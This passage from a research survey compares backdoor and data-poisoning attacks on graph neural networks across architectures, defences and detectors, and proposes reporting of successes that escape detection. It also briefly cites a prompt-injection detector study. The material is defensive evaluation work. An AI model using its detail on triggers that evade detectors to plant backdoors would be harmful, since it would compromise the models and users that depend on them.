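| PubMed | GAT | 86.4 ± 2.6% | 94.2 ± 1.5% | 93.8 ± 2.6% |
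| Flickr | GCN | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 96.9 ± 2.3% | 98.8 ± 1.6% |
| Flickr | GraphSAGE | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 91.5 ± 2.1% | 94.8 ± 1.8% |
| Flickr | GAT | 66.2 ± 34.9% | 96.2 ± 4.2% | 95.7 ± 4.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | GCN | 83.6 ± 2.8% | 99.4 ± 0.1% | 95.6 ± 0.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | GraphSAGE | 99.6 ± 0.3% | 97.7 ± 0.1% | 94.2 ± 0.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | GAT | 94.3 ± 2.5% | 97.6 ± 0.1% | 95.4 ± 1.3% |

On every dataset, the attack with the highest success rate depends on the architecture. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. On Cora, a different attack comes first on each architecture, but UGBA leads DPGBA by only 0.6 points on GCN, and GTA leads DPGBA by only 0.7 points on GraphSAGE. Both gaps are about the size of their standard errors.

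The clearest reversal is on OGB-arxiv, where UGBA beats GTA by 15.8 points on GCN but loses by 1.9 on GraphSAGE. The 1.9-point gap is small but about 13 times its standard error. The reversal may still depend on the set-up, because UGBA beat GTA on all three architectures in the original UGBA tests, which used 160 poisoned nodes instead of 565.

On Flickr, GTA is the strongest of the three attacks on GCN and GraphSAGE but the weakest on GAT, so its published average of 88.6% is far from its result on any one architecture. But GTA's success rate on GAT varies so much between runs that UGBA's 30-point lead over it is only about twice the standard error of that lead. Attention could explain the variation if some trained GATs give the trigger link a high weight and others a low one. Recording that weight in each run would test this.

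Most of the changes in rank come from GTA. Its success rate varies across architectures by 34 points on Flickr and 16 on OGB-arxiv, while DPGBA's varies by at most four points on any one dataset.

The weights calculated above do not predict these results well. An average OGB-arxiv node has about 14 links, so the trigger node would have a weight of 0.13 in a GCN and 0.07 in GraphSAGE. Yet GTA does 16 points better against GraphSAGE than against the GCN. What the model learns from the poisoned nodes evidently matters more than the initial weight.

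Architecture can matter even more in graph classification. Yang, Doan and colleagues (2022) introduced TRAP in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*. TRAP uses a surrogate GCN to choose up to five links to add or delete in each graph. They compared it with GTA and with a fixed random subgraph, as used in SBA. The table shows success rates on FRANKENSTEIN, a set of 4,337 molecules.

| Victim | Fixed subgraph | GTA | TRAP |
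|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.6% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 86.8% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GAT | 50.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% |
| GIN | 92.1% | 68.0% | 98.2% |

The fixed subgraph loses to GTA by 39 points on GAT but beats it by 24 on GIN. This may be partly because GIN sums the vectors of a node's neighbours. Each of the fixed subgraph's five nodes is linked to about three of the others, whereas an atom in these molecules has about two links. If the neighbours' vectors are alike, the extra link increases their sum by about 50% but leaves their average unchanged. Summing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the fixed subgraph also works well against GraphSAGE, which usually averages.

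Yang, Doan and colleagues give no standard deviations. The fixed subgraph's four rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 189 graphs, so each probably comes from a single run. Gaps of 24 and 39 points are too large for the sample of test graphs alone to explain, but a new split of the data might change them considerably.

They also doubled the width of the victim's layers without changing the architecture. On PROTEINS, another graph dataset, GTA's success rate against GAT fell from 52.9% to 19.4%, below the fixed subgraph's 24.2%. Depth had less effect in a test by Xi and colleagues, where GTA succeeded 95.4% of the time against a one-layer GCN and 99.1% against a three-layer one. A comparison of attacks therefore needs to fix the model's size as well as its architecture.

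Some attacks are so strong that the architecture hardly affects success. *BadImplant* (2026) reports success rates above 99.7% on GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN for an attack with several target classes, tested on graphs made from CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy still drops by different amounts, from 0.75 points on GCN to 2.79 on GIN. With success rates this close to 100%, a smaller poisoning budget would better test whether the architecture affects success.

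### Experiments that cannot separate the causes

The most obvious mistake is to compare attacks tested on different architectures. On Cora, UGBA leads GTA by 10 points when both are tested on GAT, but comparing UGBA's 94.3% on GAT with GTA's 96.0% on GraphSAGE would make GTA look slightly stronger. This mistake can easily happen when a paper takes its baseline figures from earlier publications.

Pairing each dataset with a single architecture causes a different problem. Xi and colleagues tested GTA on Bitcoin transactions with GAT and on Facebook pages with GraphSAGE. It succeeded 89.7% of the time on Bitcoin and 69.1% on Facebook. They suggest that Facebook's features are harder to exploit because each can take only two values. That may be right, but the 20.6-point gap could also come from the architecture:

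$$\text{gap} = \text{effect of dataset} + \text{effect of architecture}$$

One measured gap cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the dataset. Differences in the target class's share of nodes explain very little of the gap. The target class holds about 27% of the Bitcoin nodes and 10% of the Facebook nodes, and correcting for this leaves a gap of about 20 points. Running both architectures on both datasets would separate the two effects and show whether the architecture matters more on one dataset than on the other.

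The pairing still allows comparisons within a dataset, because GTA and its two simpler versions all attacked the same model. Xi and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment on a different part of the system, putting three different classifiers on top of the same GNN, a GCN. GTA's success rate ranged from 90.1% to 99.5%, and the three attacks ranked in the same order with every classifier.

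A third problem arises when the attacker's surrogate shares the victim's architecture. The trigger then exploits the rule it was designed for, so the result may overstate how well the attack would work against an unknown model. TRAP's results allow a rough estimate of this advantage. The fixed subgraph needs no surrogate, so its success rate indicates how easy each architecture is to backdoor in general. The table averages the rates over four datasets.

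| Victim | Fixed subgraph | TRAP, GCN surrogate | TRAP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 48.9% | 80.5% | 32 points |
| GAT | 38.1% | 74.0% | 36 points |
| GIN | 59.4% | 76.0% | 17 points |
| GraphSAGE | 55.1% | 68.8% | 14 points |

TRAP succeeds most often on GCN, the architecture of its surrogate model. Its lead over the fixed subgraph is about twice as large on GCN as on GIN or GraphSAGE, which suggests that it helps when the surrogate and the attacked model share an architecture. But the lead is slightly larger on GAT than on GCN, so similarity between the architectures probably matters more than an exact match.

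A mismatch between the surrogate and target models does not always weaken an attack. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) studies a non-backdoor attack that damages a model when its owner removes data from it. The attack used a GCN surrogate but hurt GAT more than GCN, and on Cora it reduced GAT's accuracy to nearly random. Similarly, GTA did worst on GCN in the OGB-arxiv tests, even though all the attacks there used a GCN surrogate. But Ngo and colleagues found that optimised attacks lose most of their advantage against defended models, which shows that a mismatch can also weaken an attack.

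An experimenter can avoid the issue by testing an attack that has no surrogate. ChemBack, the attack in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, chooses its triggers by chemical similarity and uses no model. The paper tests it on five architectures with five seeds each, keeping the split, poisoning rate, target class and training settings the same. Unpoisoned models of the five architectures differ in accuracy by less than 2.5 points on each dataset. Any large difference in the attack's success would therefore be hard to attribute to a surrogate, the split or a generally weak model. For attacks that need a surrogate, an experimenter could instead test every pairing of surrogate and victim architectures.

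### Does detectability change too?

A detector that inspects only the data should give the same result for every victim architecture, provided the attacker's surrogate stays the same. The poisoned graph is then identical, and the detector runs before the victim's training starts. The outlier filter's results in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues fit this expectation. It reduced the success rates of GTA and UGBA to 0% on all three architectures and all four datasets, while DPGBA's fell by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

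The success rate after a defence can vary between architectures even when the defence detects the same things. Prune compares only features, so it cuts the same links for every victim model. In the original UGBA tests on Flickr, the attack's success rate after pruning was 99.9% on GCN, 98.9% on GraphSAGE and 72.2 ± 27.5% on GAT. These rates don't measure stealth, so the lower rate on GAT doesn't mean that UGBA's triggers are easier to find when the victim is a GAT.

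Defences that use the model's predictions may behave differently on each architecture. Randomized smoothing, which deletes random parts of the input, shows how much a prediction depends on triggers but does not identify them. Dong and colleagues tested it on Cora against four attacks, including their own, ABARC.

| Attack | GAT, no defence | GAT, smoothing | GraphSAGE, no defence | GraphSAGE, smoothing |
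|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 74.5% | 63.1% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| GTA | 96.3% | 80.4% | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| UGBA | 94.8% | 73.8% | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| ABARC | 98.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.6% |

Smoothing lowered UGBA's success rate by 21 points on GAT and 13 on GraphSAGE. It also changed how the three older attacks ranked: EXP, which alters a node's own features, remained the weakest on GAT but became the strongest on GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours', which may help a feature trigger keep working when links disappear.

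How easily a backdoor can be removed from a trained model also varies. In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models further on clean data and measured how often GTA still worked on PROTEINS. Before the further training, GTA succeeded 93.9% of the time on average.

| Clean data used | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
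| 15% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% |

The paper gives only the average starting success rate, so GIN may have started lower than GCN and GAT. But GIN must have started at about 82% or higher to produce that average, because the other two could not have exceeded 100%. With 5% clean data, GIN's rate therefore fell by at least 39 points, while GCN's and GAT's fell by at most 16. Some of GIN's fall may be due to general damage to the model, because its clean accuracy was only 59.7% at that point, compared with about 70% for the other two.

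None of these results is a detection rate. Papers usually report precision and recall by dataset and attack, as *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* does. Its defence, PRAETORIAN, has an average precision of 98%, but its recall falls below 80% for SBA and GTA on PubMed. The paper attributes the low recall partly to triggers in which only one node interacts with the target, which weakens the signal from correlations inside the trigger. Reporting these results by architecture as well would show whether detectability also changes with the architecture.

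Such a table would need to list which model the detector uses. RIGBD scores nodes with a GCN that the defender trains, so the nodes it flags should not depend on the architecture of the final model. The results might change if the defender used a GAT for scoring instead. A GAT that attends strongly to a trigger should change its prediction sharply when the link to the trigger is removed, so the triggers that work best on a GAT might also be the easiest to find. This would be simple to test, because the defender can choose any scoring model.

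### Hardened models and foundation models

Backdoor attacks are usually tested on GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN because their aggregation rules are simple, public and different from one another, and because results for older attacks on them already exist. It is also reasonable to guess that an ordinary user would train one of these models. But none was designed to resist an attack, and all four learn from one labelled dataset at a time.

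Hardened models change the aggregation rule to limit the influence of suspicious neighbours. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) compares its proposed defence with several of these models. RobustGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to neighbours with high variance. SoftMedian takes a weighted average in which neighbours far from the median count for less, so a trigger node with extreme features should lose most of its influence.

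UGBA's similarity rule is well suited to getting past GNNGuard, which targets links between dissimilar nodes. In the original tests on Flickr, UGBA succeeded 99.9% of the time against GNNGuard and 99.2% against RobustGCN. Its success rate against RobustGCN on OGB-arxiv was 95.4%.

Results for other attacks vary far more. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that one attack on Cora succeeded 7.1% of the time against GNNGuard and 68.9% against RobustGCN. On Flickr the order reversed, and the same attack succeeded 98.2% of the time against GNNGuard and 0% against RobustGCN. Another attack succeeded 100% of the time against GNNGuard on Cora. Models described as robust can therefore still be vulnerable to backdoors, and an attack's success rate against one hardened model is a poor guide to its success rate against another.

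Graph foundation models differ more fundamentally, because their developers pre-train them on several graphs and users then adapt them to a new graph with few labels. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* tests its attack, GFM-BA, on three of these models, with five labelled examples per class. When the attack had to make the model predict a chosen class on Cora, it succeeded 90.4% of the time against GCOPE, 100% against SAMGPT and 96.6% against MDGPT.

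The older attacks in that paper rank differently on different foundation models. On PubMed, after a filter removed links between dissimilar nodes, CrossBA succeeded 90.7% of the time on GCOPE, compared with 48.7% for a version of GCBA. On SAMGPT, the GCBA version did better, with 86.3% against 74.1% for CrossBA, although that gap is only about twice its standard error. GCBA could not run on MDGPT because GCBA requires a particular kind of pre-training.

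GFM-BA also leaves the pre-trained model's parameters unchanged. It searches for triggers that exploit the model's existing responses, which the paper calls a latent backdoor. The control described earlier tests triggers on an unpoisoned model, and by that standard GFM-BA is closer to evasion. The success rates for GTA and UGBA on a GCN are meant to measure how well the model learns a backdoor from poisoned data, but GFM-BA's rates do not measure this for a foundation model.

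Even attacks with the same name may not be comparable across these settings. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* attacks GraphCLIP, a foundation model that uses a language model, and includes GTA as a baseline. To make GTA work there, the paper keeps only GTA's trigger generation and uses it in prompt tuning, which adjusts a small added input instead of retraining the whole model. The paper also treats each node's surroundings as a separate graph to classify. A low score for this version of GTA could be due to GraphCLIP, prompt tuning or the changes to GTA.

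*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) argues that older attacks transfer badly because they rely too much on one way of training and because their trigger generators are too simple. Its attack, CP-GBA, builds a small set of reusable subgraph triggers and optimises them through prompt learning so that they do not depend on one model. To test the paper's explanation for poor transfer, an experimenter would need to change the training method while keeping the architecture fixed, and then do the reverse.

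## What should a backdoor paper report?

Researchers can make their own attack look better without misreporting anything, by giving it a larger budget, a weaker detector or more tuning than its rivals. Most of these advantages disappear if the researchers set the conditions in advance and use the same ones for every attack. The evaluation below is for a new attack on node classification, though most of it would also suit graph classification or a new defence.

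### Before tuning the attack

A backdoor paper should first report its threat model, including what the attacker can see, whether the attacker can change labels, how many training nodes the attacker may poison, and how many nodes and links each trigger may have. It should also state whether the defender has the training graph or only the finished model. The same limits should apply to every attack the paper compares. *BadGCL*, for example, compares its attack on models that learn a series of tasks with ten older attacks that were not designed for that setting. It lets all ten poison only the first task, with the same budget as the new attack.

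Next, the researcher should choose the detectors before tuning the attack, because afterwards it is too easy to pick ones that the attack happens to pass. The detectors should also cover different kinds of check. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* compares its defence with three kinds of method: filters that clean the graph (Prune and outlier removal), training that resists backdoors (RIGBD), and hardened architectures (RobustGCN and GNNGuard). Hardened architectures flag nothing, so they can't be used to measure detectability. A reasonable panel might be Prune (how similar a node is to its neighbours), an outlier detector (how unusual the node is), RIGBD (how much its prediction depends on a few links) and DShield (which features drive the prediction). The researcher should leave at least one detector out of the tuning, to test whether the triggers pass a check they weren't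 adjusted for.

Every attack should use the same splits and the same attacked test nodes, and get the same amount of tuning. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends either default settings for all methods or equal tuning effort for all. If a paper's main claim is about undetected successes, the researcher should tune all the attacks for undetected successes. Selecting DPGBA's settings by success rate alone, for example, would tend to reduce the weight on its concealment term, and the attack would then look easier to detect than it needs to be.

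### Successes that the detector misses

A joint measure counts an attack as successful only if the victim model puts the attacked node into the target class and the detector doesn't flag it. For *m* attacked test nodes, all from outside the target class, the joint share is

$$J(\alpha) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{+}) = t \ \text{ and } \ s(x_i^{+}) \le c_\alpha\right]$$

Here *s* is the highest suspicion score among the attacked node and its trigger nodes, and $c_\alpha$ is the cut-off at which the detector flags a fraction *α* of clean nodes. *J* means little without a stated *α*, because a detector that flags every node brings it to zero.

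The researcher should set the cut-off on clean nodes, so it is the same for every attack. In their outlier tests, Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead removed the top 3% of nodes in each poisoned graph. On Cora, the false positive rate is then 1.7% if the filter catches every trigger node and 3.0% if it catches none. Taking the highest of several scores also raises the chance of a false positive. At a 1% false positive rate per node, four ordinary nodes with independent scores have a 3.9% chance of at least one flag, so even a perfectly disguised three-node trigger would sometimes be flagged.

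Suppose attack A succeeds on 95% of attacked nodes and attack B on 45%, but the detector flags 99% of the nodes attacked by A and 5% of those attacked by B. If success and flagging are independent, A succeeds undetected on about 1% of attacked nodes (0.95 × 0.01) and B on about 43% (0.45 × 0.95). B is far more dangerous to anyone who runs this detector, but a paper that reported only success rates would rank A first.

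Independence is not guaranteed. If the detector flags a share *q* of attacked nodes, the two separate rates only show that

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} - q) \ \le\ J \ \le\ \min(\text{ASR},\ 1 - q)$$

The range is 0% to 1% for A and 40% to 45% for B, so B's share is higher however success and detection are related. The range is much wider for less extreme attacks. With 70% success and 50% flagged, multiplying gives 35%, but the true share that succeed unflagged could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

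Dependence can lower or raise the joint share. Extreme feature values make a trigger both more effective and more conspicuous, so the detector may catch mainly the triggers that work. A detector like RIGBD, which looks for predictions that change when links are removed, would have this tendency by design, because a failed trigger has little effect on the prediction. Nodes that already resemble the target class have the opposite effect, because the attacker can flip them more easily and a trigger that imitates that class also looks more natural beside them.

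Researchers therefore have to count the joint successes node by node. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether attack success depended on detection in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For two production detectors, attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time when the detector missed them and 37% to 46% when it caught them. Multiplying the two rates would have worked well there, but a result from text detectors is not evidence about triggers on graphs.

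Researchers already use this measure for evasion attacks. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) defines a Joint Success Rate and reports it at the detector cut-off where it equals the share of clean inputs rejected. The false positive rate therefore differs between attacks, so a fixed rate is better for comparisons. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the false positive rate alongside an Undetected Rate, the share of adversarial inputs that fool the classifier without being detected.

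*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* already counts detected molecules as failed attacks at test time. Its check, ChemGuard, rejects a molecule if its text description is chemically invalid or does not match its graph. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, ChemGuard reduced the UGBA attack's success rate from 97.1% to 22.8%. ChemGuard also screened the training data and admitted only 24% of UGBA's poisoned molecules, so the drop reflects both a weaker backdoor and rejections at test time.

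The separate rates would help explain another of the paper's results. On SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, UGBA still succeeded 53.1% of the time with the check in place, although only 8.6% of its poisoned training molecules had passed. If the paper followed its own definition, at least 53.1% of the test molecules with triggers must have passed. It is unclear why a so much larger share would pass the same check at test time. The paper also measures clean accuracy only on molecules that pass, so clean accuracy does not reflect how many clean molecules the check rejects.

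### A template table

The table below shows one way to report results for a single dataset and architecture. All the figures are invented. Both detectors have a false positive rate of 1%, and the victim model trains on the poisoned graph without filtering.

| Input | ASR, model trained on clean data | ASR, poisoned model | Flagged by detector 1 | Joint share, detector 1 | Flagged by detector 2 | Joint share, detector 2 | Clean accuracy |
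|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5% | – | 1% | – | 1% | – | 85.0% |
| Random trigger | 6% | 14% | 4% | 13% | 50% | 7% | 84.9% |
| Attack A | 12% | 95% | 99% | 0.8% | 10% | 86% | 84.7% |
| Attack B | 8% | 45% | 5% | 43% | 60% | 9% | 84.8% |

The top row gives the floor, the false positive rates and the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. The first column of results shows how much each trigger achieves without a backdoor. In a real table each figure would have a standard deviation across splits, and the caption would give the budget, the target class and the number of attacked nodes. The number of attacked nodes matters when a joint share is close to zero. If a researcher finds no undetected successes among 250 attacked nodes, the true share could still be about 1.2%.

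Each architecture needs its own version of this table, because an average could hide a reversal like the one between UGBA and GTA on OGB-arxiv. Defences that filter the training data or retrain the model need a second table, with the remaining success rate, the clean accuracy and the share of training triggers found. Clean accuracy is essential there because a defence can stop an attack and still leave the model useless. In image tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD reduced the average attack success rate to 0.0% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, but the defended models classified only 3.5% of clean images correctly.

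Researchers could also publish the poisoned graphs and a file that lists, for each attacked node, the victim model's prediction and each detector's score. Others could then calculate the joint share at any false positive rate.

### What it costs

A thorough comparison might include five attacks, four defence settings (none and three defences), four architectures, four datasets, five splits and three seeds:

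$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = 4{,}800 \text{ victim trainings}$$

This does not include tuning. The models trained on clean data add only 240 trainings, or 5%, because the same model can classify the triggers of all five attacks.

Published tests cover parts of this grid. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reports clean accuracy and success rate for five attacks under four settings: no defence, Prune, outlier detection and RIGBD. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used GCN, GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE on four datasets of whole graphs.

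The computing time depends far more on the models than on the number of runs. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computation for 2,798 successful experiments on image models, or almost an hour and a half each. At that rate, the grid's 4,800 runs would take about 290 days. A two-layer GNN is much smaller, and if each took a minute to train, all 4,800 would take 80 hours on one machine.

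A researcher with less computing time can reduce the grid in stages.

| Change | Trainings left | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | – |
| One seed per split instead of three | 1,600 | A separate estimate of the variation between seeds |
| Only one of the two small citation networks, Cora and PubMed | 1,200 | A second test on a similar graph |
| Defences on two architectures only | 750 | Defended results for the other two |

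Cutting seeds reduces precision the least. With the spreads assumed earlier, 6 points between splits and 3 between runs, going from three seeds to one raises the standard error only from 2.8 to 3.0 points. Keeping three seeds but cutting the splits from five to two would save fewer trainings, leaving 1,920, and would raise the standard error to 4.4 points.

Detectors that inspect only the data also reduce the compute needed, because one run covers all four architectures if the surrogate stays the same. Even the smallest version can keep the random trigger and the models trained on clean data, since they take little compute.

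### Objections

A paper can report an attack's detectability, even though it depends on the detector, by stating which detectors were used. Success rate also depends on the architecture, the split and the target class, and researchers deal with that by stating them. The choice of detector can matter a lot. In the molecular tests on SIDER, UGBA succeeded 86.2% of the time without a defence, 82.4% with DShield and 41.3% with RIGBD. A researcher who tested only DShield would conclude that defences barely affect UGBA.

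Papers should report detection even though many organisations that train GNNs may never check for poisoned data. Without a check, the joint share equals the success rate, which is the relevant risk for those organisations, so the table should also include the undefended success rate. But an organisation deciding whether to start checking needs to know how much a check would help. Some data also passes through checks that were not designed for security. Chemistry software routinely rejects invalid molecules, and a check of this kind was enough to stop most of UGBA's attacks on Tox21.

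A single joint number also doesn't show the balance between success and concealment. A joint share of 50% could come from an attack that always works but is flagged half the time, or from one that works half the time and is never flagged. This matters because one flag may lead the defender to the rest of the attack. Detector 1 flags only 5% of attack B's triggers, but if the attacker uses it on 20 accounts and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 64%. At a false positive rate of 1%, that flag could still get lost among the false alarms. Readers therefore need the success rate and the flagged share as well as the joint share, ideally with a curve showing how the joint share changes with the false positive rate.

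Averaging over detectors hides even more information. In the template, a defender who can choose the better detector for each attack limits A's joint share to 0.8% and B's to 9%, so B is more dangerous against that defender. But A's average joint share is higher, at 43% compared with 26% for B. The average is useful only if the two detectors are about equally common in practice.

### How far shared evaluations have come

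A shared benchmark would save researchers from having to build this whole comparison for every paper. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides one for evasion attacks, with public leaderboards, five datasets of 2,680 to 659,574 nodes, twelve attacks and five defences. It includes no backdoor attacks because its models always train on trusted data.

They found that the most robust architecture differed between datasets, and that nodes with few links were easier to attack. On their largest graph, a citation network, the strongest attack reduced a GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on the third of test nodes with the fewest links, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the third with the most. Two general techniques, layer normalisation and training on attacked examples, outperformed defences designed for graphs. Changing the attacker's budget hardly affected the rankings.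 The limited evidence on backdoors is similar, since GTA beat SBA at every budget tested on OGB-arxiv.

The leaderboard addresses the problem with averages by giving more weight to the most damaging attacks. For each defence, Zheng and colleagues order the attacks from most to least damaging and give the *i*-th a weight proportional to 1/*i*². With six entries, the most damaging attack gets 67% of the weight. The same rule applied to the two detectors in the template would give nearly equal scores, 18% for A and 16% for B. The choice of summary can therefore decide which attack looks better, which is another reason to publish the separate results.

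*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of graph backdoors so far, but it covers federated learning, in which several participants train on their own data and a server merges their models. It tests 1,725 configurations, five times each, on 13 datasets and three architectures. Most attacks on node classification succeeded more than 90% of the time with a GCN, while the highest rate on graph classification was 82.2%. The backdoor also spread to participants who had poisoned nothing, with success rates of up to about 25% for node classification and 62% for graph classification.

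Many effects depended on the architecture. In node classification, a larger trigger raised the success rate on GCN but lowered it on GAT and GraphSAGE. Liu and colleagues changed one factor at a time and kept the rest at default values. This takes far fewer experiments than a full grid, but it cannot show whether, for example, trigger size matters more at a low poisoning rate. They also simplify some of the results in their list of takeaways. They write that a higher poisoning rate increases success, but in their node-classification tests success fell slightly as the rate rose.

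For this topic, the main gap in Bkd-FedGNN is that it doesn't measure how easily a detector finds the triggers, only clean accuracy and success rates. It tests defences against only one attack, a random trigger in a random position, and finds that the defences have limited effect.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, mostly at nine leading AI and security conferences. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. About 58% tested an attacker who adapts to the defence, although the review's introduction calls such tests almost non-existent. About 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images.

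Their own tests covered more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four architectures and three image datasets. Results on easy data did not reliably predict results on hard data. On ImageNet-1K, the largest of the three datasets, only one defence, MetaSift, kept clean accuracy high while nearly eliminating the backdoor. In ten repetitions of a single setting, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Several defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. They used default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably understated how well some defences perform. These figures don't transfer directly to graphs, but graph studies also need repeated runs and tests without an attack.

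Image researchers also have a common benchmark, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), with shared code and a public leaderboard. It tested 12 attacks against 16 defences in 11,492 evaluations.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no equivalent for backdoors on centralised GNNs, which one party trains on a whole dataset. The large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes no backdoor attacks. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy and Sazonov, 2026) presents a general open-source toolkit for analysing, interpreting and defending GNNs. The toolkit includes ready-made datasets and models, but not a set of comparable backdoor results. Each new paper therefore still has to choose and rerun its own baselines, as *BadGCL* did with ten in November 2026.
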